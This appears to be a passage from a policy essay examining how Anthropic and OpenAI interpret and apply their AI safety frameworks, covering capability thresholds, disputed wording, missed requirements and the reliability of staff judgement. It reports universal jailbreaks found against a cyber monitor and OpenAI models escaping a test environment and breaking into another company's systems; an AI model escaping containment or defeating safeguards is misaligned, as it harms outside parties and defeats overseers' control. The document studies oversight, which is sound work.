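After the conversations about Opus 4.6, the average could thus have been near zero, but the conversations did not establish that it was. If all 15 had instead chosen METR's suggested option of less than 1%, the average would have been below 1%.

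The true chance could lie outside the range of the staff's estimates, because colleagues who use the same model, hear the same opinions and work for the same company may all be wrong in the same direction. The question was also about entry-level researchers, so an average of 24% for Mythos Preview would not mean a 24% chance that it could replace the whole research staff.

### What replaced the survey

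Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported no staff survey of this kind. It gave daily use as the most significant factor, "as with prior models", and supported this with internal measures of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. These measures combined estimates of productivity with data on how staff used the models. They showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering work, but no sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic published few details, for competitive reasons.

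In its August Risk Report, Anthropic again found that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic's concrete tests had become saturated, and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

Anthropic had also built a new test called CoBench. The model receives a copy of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another AI model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. CoBench is closer to real work than the old tests, and unlike the surveys it has known answers. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic wrote that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, so staff once more had a test that could provide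 evidence that a model had not reached the threshold.

CoBench still requires judgement. Somebody chose the 85% mark, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful. Staff trusted their experience over the reassuring score, and Anthropic suggested that the test might have understated the newer model, which tended to run shorter investigations.

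Their impression of Mythos 5.1 had some outside support. METR found that the model did very well on a task with constant, objective feedback but was below expert level on open-ended research and argument. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly, and it relied mostly on information from the company.

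OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to make similar judgements. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in December 2025, set the "High" level for self-improvement at a gain equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of Google DeepMind's levels described a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Neither company appears to have published a staff survey on the question or identified an official whose impression settled it. They may rely less on unwritten judgement than Anthropic does, or disclose less about it.

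### Skill, rules or drift

Much of this case fits the view that unwritten judgement reflects skill. Staff did not need to break a rule, because since 2024 the policy had asked for an affirmative case instead of particular tests. They recognised that the old tests were no longer informative and looked for better evidence, much as Orr's technicians did when the manual did not cover a problem. For Opus 4.6, METR agreed with their conclusion.

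Anthropic also went beyond its policy when it thought a model was dangerous. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and noted that the policy had not required this. For the first time, it carried out a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before allowing wide use inside the company. Those decisions made release slower or narrower, as the skill view predicts some decisions will.

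Defenders of written rules would point out that Anthropic's models passed the 0.6 mark and that staff later reported a productivity gain above the threefold limit. The company had a sensible explanation each time, since short tasks are not a whole job and individual productivity is not overall progress. But by April an outsider could not tell what result would have led to the opposite finding. Anthropic did not state how many of the 18 employees would have had to answer "yes", or what the officer would have had to see. The 85% mark on CoBench is an improvement if the company treats a higher score as a reason to reconsider, rather than just looking for another test.

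The same history could be an example of drift. Anthropic began with tests that had fixed marks, added a survey with numerical limits, and came to rely mainly on one official's impression. Meanwhile, the threshold rose from doing the work of one junior researcher to doing that of the entire research staff. The phrase "as with prior models" resembles the appeal to earlier flights that Vaughan found at NASA. Each finding that a model was below the threshold also spared the company extra obligations.

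Yet skilful and honest staff would have produced the same run of findings if the models were below the threshold. The engineers Vaughan studied also grew more comfortable with damaged O-rings as flights returned safely, whereas Anthropic reported less confidence in April than for any earlier model, and even less in August. The run ended with the November decision that Zinner reported, which Anthropic based on its expectations of future models. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR's reviewers thought plausible, staff recognised this about four months late; otherwise, they applied the threshold before any model required them to.

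## Disputed readings and missed requirements

Anthropic's decisions about AI research depended mainly on what its models could do. In other disputes, people agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what a framework's wording required. In several of these, both the wording and the company's reading of it are public, so outsiders can see how a company interprets its own rules.

### "Significantly help" and new weapons

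Anthropic's policy has two weapons thresholds, a lower one for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, a model reached the higher threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make or obtain these new weapons and use them.

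Six weeks later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" the model and many others already gave significant help. A model that makes biologists more productive in general will also make biologists working on a weapon more productive.

Anthropic instead wrote that the threshold was meant to mark a large jump in what a team could do, comparable to having a world-leading expert always available. By that standard, it found Mythos Preview below the threshold. Specialists who tested the model thought it was very good at combining published research but weak at finding new approaches and at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial with biology PhD graduates, every plan produced with the model had critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

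Anthropic had two good arguments for reading the threshold by its purpose. First, if any general boost to productivity counted, a model would cross the higher threshold about as soon as it crossed the lower one, making the higher one useless. Second, the company noted that its standard resembled the one in an earlier edition of the policy, which described raising a team of new PhD biologists almost to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic therefore did not invent this demanding reading just for this model.

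A defender of written rules would reply that Anthropic itself chose the looser words when it rewrote the whole policy only six weeks earlier, and that readers should not need an old edition to understand the current one. Anthropic also published its interpretation in the same document as its finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff decided what the words meant before they saw the test results.

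The company then revised the text. Since May 2026, the higher threshold has applied to any model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, that the missing specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. The new threshold is clearer than "significantly help" and harder for a model to reach.

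The change in wording mattered by August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in that month's Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that statement would be hard to distinguish from an admission that the models had crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it reasonable to treat the replacement of scarce experts as the main danger, but worried about a threshold that considers nothing else.

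The choice of reading mattered less than the word "threshold" suggests. Under version 3.0, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and give policymakers recommendations on detecting the most likely threats. It had not promised to hold back a model, so accepting the literal reading would have meant more work and an alarming announcement, but not necessarily a delay.

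### Launch partners and "public deployment"

Mythos Preview also raised a question about timing. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion of risk "when we publicly deploy" a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, but it did not define "publicly deploy".

Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable, but never made it generally available. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use the model for defence. It published the system card and a separate misalignment risk report at the same time.

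Critics noticed signs in Anthropic's launch documents that its first partners had already been using the model for weeks, and they concluded that the company had missed its requirement. They pointed out that Anthropic cited the duty to publish a discussion in the system card and then fulfilled it there, which suggests that it regarded even this restricted release as a public deployment. If giving the model to about 40 more organisations counted, they argued, then giving it to the launch partners must have counted too, since those companies' software runs much of the internet.

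Others thought "public" naturally meant that ordinary people could use the model. On that reading the duty never arose, and Anthropic either published its analysis voluntarily or adapted text it had drafted when it still planned a general release. Its wording in the system card supports both readings. Anthropic wrote that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners", but also wrote in a footnote that "the model has not been released". It does not appear to have explained publicly which meaning it applied to the early partners.

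A second rule covered models that only staff used. If Anthropic determined that such a model could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion. It published on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, so it was late only if it had made that determination before 8 March. The policy set no deadline for making the determination.

The word "significant" was open to interpretation here too. Anthropic judged the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers who take "significant" to mean large in absolute terms will conclude that the rule never applied, while those who take it to mean clearly greater than before may conclude that it did.

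If the critics were right about the partners, Anthropic departed from its policy for several weeks, because the partners had the model before outsiders had an analysis of its risks. That would not mean that any safeguard was missing. Anthropic has since rewritten the 30-day rule, but version 3.4 still does not define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model falls under the rule, so the same dispute could happen again.

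### OpenAI's precaution and its ambiguous wording

OpenAI faced a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It began by applying its framework strictly. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

Under the framework, a "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had set a warning threshold on each of three sets of tests, measuring skill at finding and exploiting flaws, consistency, and the ability to carry out a whole operation on a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short of at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

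OpenAI could have argued against the "High" rating. It considered passing all three tests necessary for the rating but not sufficient, and listed several ways in which the tests were easier than a real attack. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one of its more realistic test suites. OpenAI still accepted the rating because it could not rule out that the model warranted it. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's marks for AI research, Anthropic looked for other evidence that the model was below the threshold.

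The rating had drawbacks. OpenAI began sending some risky requests to a less capable model, and customers who often used the more dangerous functions had to verify their identity. In a deliberately difficult test of the program that monitored conversations, about three-quarters of the model's answers it flagged were false alarms.

But under the framework, OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a safeguard, and found six that fully defeated the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, although it needed repeated attempts. OpenAI decided the testers' findings need not block the release, because it had other layers of protection and could fix the weaknesses. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found the risk "sufficiently" minimised, as the framework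 required.

The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune reported that the framework also required protections against misalignment for models with high cyber risk. These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

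OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a system card note. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its ambiguous wording could suggest that any internal use of a "High" cyber model required these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company promised to clarify this in future versions.

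Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release in any case. The critics think OpenAI departed from its framework, but OpenAI says it interpreted the framework correctly and will revise a passage it considers unclear.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Yet OpenAI wrote in the same system card that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

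None of this proves that the model could have worked alone for long enough to threaten OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous cyber skill because it could not rule that out, yet concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly test for it. OpenAI did have some protection in place, since it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months. However, it reviewed this activity only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be enough on its own if the framework's internal safeguards applied.

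### Anthropic's precautions

Anthropic has also chosen caution when the evidence was uncertain. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model had passed the lower weapons threshold, but it applied classifiers and access controls to Mythos Preview anyway. The phrase "significantly help" also appears in this threshold. Staff therefore accepted uncertain evidence of significant help as enough for the lower threshold but required a step change for the higher one.

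Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. It had found the model below its threshold for automating AI research but did not want to rely only on that subjective finding, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised to do this for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

These decisions show that staff do not always choose the least demanding reading. But Anthropic already had weapons classifiers when it applied them to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had spent months preparing its cyber safeguards. The decisions are therefore weaker evidence of what either company would do if a strict reading were much harder to follow, for example if it required the company to stop developing a model.

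### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework contains such a rating, "Critical", at which the company says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several specialists believed the models had reached "Critical".

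According to Nolan, a model meets the cyber definition if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had met this definition. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to have met it, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

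Johnston also identified a possible defence. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have exploited any of the most severe kind. That defence would apply only to the first part of the definition. The second part would depend on how well defended the target was, how new the attack was, and how much direction the models had received.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models "Critical". It said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review of the incident with outside advisers, and that the company would publish a technical report. Investigating before settling a rating is reasonable. But a commitment to halt development is supposed to take effect when the danger appears, so a company that takes weeks to classify a model needs a rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

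Outsiders could not classify the gap without an answer from OpenAI. OpenAI had no duty to halt development if the models were below the level, but it departed from its framework if they were above it and development continued.

The incident also bears on the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to be the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6, the released model involved, as "High" in cybersecurity, so the safeguards against misalignment appeared to be required even under its own narrower reading. Johnston asked where they were. A company that avoids a requirement by reading it narrowly may still have to meet it when a later model satisfies the extra condition.

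### Departures that Anthropic admitted

In these disputes the companies did not concede that they had broken a rule. Anthropic did concede it in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under a framework and listed four instances in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements. The tests it finished three days late were one of them. Anthropic also described three others:

- Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with tests they considered better. The policy could be read as requiring the company to amend the text first.
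- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish a required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. They relied on observation and rough predictions, because they had no method that could give a confident figure.

Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day lapse. Omitting the techniques is more troubling, because it can make a model look weaker than it is and could lead staff to miss a threshold. Anthropic said it had disclosed the problem internally and thought it unlikely that the model's abilities had been greatly underestimated.

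The replaced tasks are the best case for skilled judgement, since staff appear to have improved the tests while keeping their purpose, and it is debatable whether they broke a rule. With the missing safety margin, the problem was that the rule required more precision than anyone could supply. Anthropic changed or clarified the policy in response to three of the four lapses, and responded to the fourth, the missing techniques, by tracking such gaps more systematically. It concluded that it needed both more flexible rules and a better way to check compliance.

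A much larger lapse came to light in 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have allowed a review.

Since 2024 Anthropic had allowed different safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, as long as it controlled access and monitored use. In this case, outside vendors vetted the contractors, many of whom were not adequately screened, and the monitoring was off. This looks like a departure from the rule, but nobody seems to have chosen it. It resembles the hidden weakening of defences that Rasmussen described more than a deliberate reading of the rule.

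Staff later used a Claude model to search the conversations. Most of those it flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other similar problems were more likely than it had thought. The classifiers were Anthropic's response to the lower weapons threshold, so reading that threshold cautiously had not guaranteed that the safeguards worked.

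### Who decides, and how staff can object

Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps approve releases, decides what disputed words mean. The board must approve any change to the wording, and must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership reviewed the test results that determined cyber ratings.

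An employee who disagrees with a decision needs to be able to complain to someone other than the official who made it. According to *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic at first let staff report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This arrangement was weak for complaints about the officer's own judgement.

The current system offers more protection. Staff can report under their names or anonymously. They can choose someone other than the officer to receive the report, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record its findings, correct any problem it confirms and protect the person who reported it. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports the company could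 not substantiate. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. Outsiders therefore cannot take silence to mean that nobody has complained.

The system also handles missed requirements better than disputed readings. An investigator can establish that staff skipped a required test. But if an employee believes that a model "significantly helps" weapons makers, the investigator first needs to know what the phrase means, and the policy leaves that decision to the officer. The employee may be right about the literal meaning and still have no violation to report.

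### Which way the readings lean

The disputed readings tend to be convenient for the companies, according to the tally proposed earlier for detecting drift. Anthropic's reading of the higher weapons threshold meant it did not have to apply additional protections, and OpenAI's reading of its framework meant it did not have to apply safeguards to internal use. If Anthropic read "publicly deploy" to exclude its first partners, that reading gave it more time to publish. The tally excludes the "Critical" dispute because OpenAI had not given a reading.

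In the precautionary decisions, the companies took the stricter option. OpenAI accepted a "High" rating it could have contested, and Anthropic applied weapons safeguards and wrote a sabotage report without being sure that its models had crossed the relevant thresholds. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that staff always take the easier option. The companies were more often strict about what outside users could do with a model than about their own internal use or deadlines, although the sabotage report is an exception.

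The sample is too small to establish a pattern, and it includes only cases that a company or its critics chose to publicise.

Mowshowitz expects developers to depart from the literal meaning of their thresholds in both directions, ignoring a crossing that seems harmless and acting on an obvious danger that the wording doesn't cover. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case should not count. Companies must be able to loosen their rules, or they will never write strict ones. The standard for loosening them should be much higher when a model is already waiting for release, because that is when people are most likely to rationalise.

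Outsiders cannot tell from published documents whether anyone at these companies was rationalising, because an official who sincerely applied a rule's purpose could publish the same explanation as one who wanted to avoid the rule's consequences. Dated internal records would help, especially if they showed when staff first wrote down the narrower meaning, whether they had already seen the results, and who objected. Anthropic can cite an older edition of its policy to support its reading of the higher weapons threshold. OpenAI first published its clarification in the system card for the model that needed it, so its account is harder to check, though it may still be true.

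## Whether safety staff get the feedback that reliable judgement needs

An official can interpret a safety framework in good faith and still misjudge the model. The risk of this depends partly on whether the official has been able to learn from similar judgements. Two psychologists with opposite views of expertise came to agree on this.

Gary Klein, who had led the interviews with fire commanders, admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting its errors, including his own. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt as certain as before.

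Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the work must offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many such fires. But a share price already reflects any public information that could predict it, so a trader can practise for decades without learning to forecast it.

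Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and his predictions usually came true.

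Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have met the conditions for reliable judgement. People feel confident when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak. So when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formed a view of Claude Mythos Preview that the company found hard to explain, the officer's confidence was a poor guide to whether the view was accurate. The officer's experience with such judgements would be a better guide.

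### Livestock judges and stockbrokers

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about how well experts judge because they had studied different occupations. Researchers who found skill had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable, while those who found error had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists.

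Shanteau found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful groups tended to have repetitive tasks, predictable outcomes and good feedback.

Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. It also causes overconfidence, because people who are regularly right about one kind of question easily trust their judgement on another.

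Safety staff probably belong on both lists too. A trained model is stable in one sense, because staff can run the same copy thousands of times. But the harm it might do depends on how people use it, which is closer to the problem psychiatrists face. The table roughly compares the main tasks of safety staff.

| Task | When staff learn whether they were right | What a new model changes |
|---|---|---|
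| Finding ways to make a model misbehave | Within seconds or hours | Old tricks may fail, but staff can quickly try others |
| Tuning a classifier that blocks dangerous requests | Within days or months, if someone reports the error | Users and attackers adapt |
| Predicting the result of a trial with novices | After months, if anyone runs the trial | The tested model may soon be out of date |
| Estimating how much AI speeds up research | Rarely, because nobody does the same work without AI | Staff take on different work |
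| Judging whether a model would help cause a catastrophe | Almost never | It may have abilities no earlier model had |

A tester who tries to trick a model into giving forbidden advice sees the reply almost at once, and can make hundreds of attempts in a week. That is excellent practice, but the feedback is one-sided, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists while a failed one doesn't rule out that a better attack would work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in far less time than OpenAI's hired testers needed on average. A tester's hunch about where to attack therefore deserves more trust than their sense that no weaknesses remain.

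New models also change the cues that safety staff rely on, and staff have to judge each model partly by what they learned from weaker ones. A fire commander, by contrast, meets new buildings, but fire behaves as it did twenty years ago. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

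### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Doing work every day does not always correct people's judgements about it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

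The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the saving at 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

Yet the same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. This is fractionated expertise within a single job. Programmers find out how long each task took, but they never do the same task both with and without AI. Anthropic's employees were in the same position when the company asked them how much its models had raised their productivity.

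The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from programmers who knew large, complicated projects unusually well. The tools have also improved. METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 programmers (METR, 2026). Ten had been in the first trial, and this time they took 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, which could easily be due to chance.

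METR considers even these figures unreliable, because some programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. The true saving was therefore probably larger. The programmers' belief that AI made them faster may have become correct since early 2025, but if so, it was because the tools changed, not because experience had taught them to judge the effect.

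A survey suggests that measurement can correct misjudgements that experience does not. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, although they may have overcorrected, or may do work where AI helps less.

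More recent experiments avoid the problem of withheld tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to speed up the same program using a randomly assigned model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot did not measure what people could do without AI. A developer could ask its staff to predict the results of experiments like this and then show them the answer.

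Giving staff a clear answer about a whole company is much harder. Lorica reports that after METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, its estimates of how much faster the company was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

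### Novices in a biology laboratory

The weapons thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help, and here too a randomised trial surprised the experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at first including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off.

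Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Practice seems to have corrected the first group's view, perhaps because they could see when their cells had died, and that is harder to misread than a feeling of having worked quickly.

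In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known. The forecasters included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
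|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable judgement, since virologists rarely watch untrained people work without a teacher, whereas superforecasters have often made predictions and found out how accurate they were. However, the groups were small, and the differences could be due to chance.

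The result is weak evidence of what a novice could do now, with models several generations newer. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial had finished. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. He acknowledges that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

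Even a perfect trial would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that will be little evidence of who was right, because even a forecaster who said 1% thought one very unlikely. If the true chance were 1% every year, there would still be about a 50% chance of no such outbreak in 69 years.

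Learning the trial's results narrowed the range of forecasts and lowered the median to 0.2%. The forecasters may have become more accurate, or may only have moved closer to one another. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, expect an expert to outperform other people repeatedly. Nobody has yet had the chance to meet that standard in judging catastrophic risk from AI.

### What staff could learn after release

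Safety staff can reply that they do get feedback, but later than a fire commander does. They can learn from how a model behaves once millions of people use it, from checking their own forecasts against what happened, and from the incident reports that companies now publish.

Public use gives safety staff useful feedback about common events, such as which harmless questions a classifier wrongly blocks and which tricks attackers prefer. Righetti recommends introducing safeguards early for this reason. Public use is less informative about rare events. If nobody reports a weapons plot, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried, or nobody may have noticed. Staff can even lack feedback on whether a safeguard is running, as Anthropic's did for about eleven months while its weapons classifiers were off for contractors.

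Forecasting records would help with questions answered within months. Before each release, staff could record the test score they expect, how long they think hired testers will need to break a safeguard, or how many novices they expect to finish a task. But skill at these forecasts may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

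Incident reports give safety staff their closest feedback on the rare events that matter. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, its staff could check their beliefs about the models' autonomy and the strength of the barriers against what happened. As with the shuttle's damaged O-rings, staff would also need records of harmless cases, and they could misread an incident that did no harm as a sign of safety.

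### Where judgement deserves trust, and why rules lack outcomes too

Outsiders have good reason to trust an experienced tester who says a safeguard looks weak, or an engineer who doubts a test score after watching the model work. They have some reason to trust predictions about trials from people with a published record. They have little reason to trust an unexplained feeling about whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, however able the person is.

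Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem" for judgements that nobody can score, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and each take two minutes to write down why. This lets people voice doubts that they might otherwise suppress as the organisation commits to a plan, but it does not show which doubts are correct.

Replacing judgement with a fixed rule does not solve the problem, because whoever writes the rule also needs to know past outcomes. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it will not soon become obsolete. Catastrophic risk from AI meets almost none of these requirements.

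The laboratory trial shows how the shortage can affect a rule that sounds rigorous. So few novices finished the core tasks that, according to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a developer had promised to treat a model as dangerous when a trial like this one found a statistically significant benefit, the rule would have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing a model that doubled those odds.

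The developer could reverse the rule and treat the model as dangerous unless the trial ruled out a benefit above a certain size. The pooled results probably rule out a benefit above about 2.6-fold for a typical task. But someone would still have to decide whether a 2.6-fold benefit was tolerable.

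## Companies that write, apply and revise their own rules

The people who decide how much help to a novice is tolerable are employed by the AI developer that wants to release the model. The developer also wrote the rule they apply and can change it, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a national guideline can ignore it but not rewrite it.

| | Doctors | Challenger's engineers | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
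| Who writes the rule | Mostly national bodies and specialist societies | NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol | The developer |
| Who applies it | The doctor treating the patient | The same two organisations | The developer's staff and executives |
| Who gains from a lenient reading | Sometimes the doctor, in time or pay | NASA, in launches, and the contractor | The developer and its shareholders, often including staff |
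| Who bears the harm | The patient | The crew | Mostly people outside the company |

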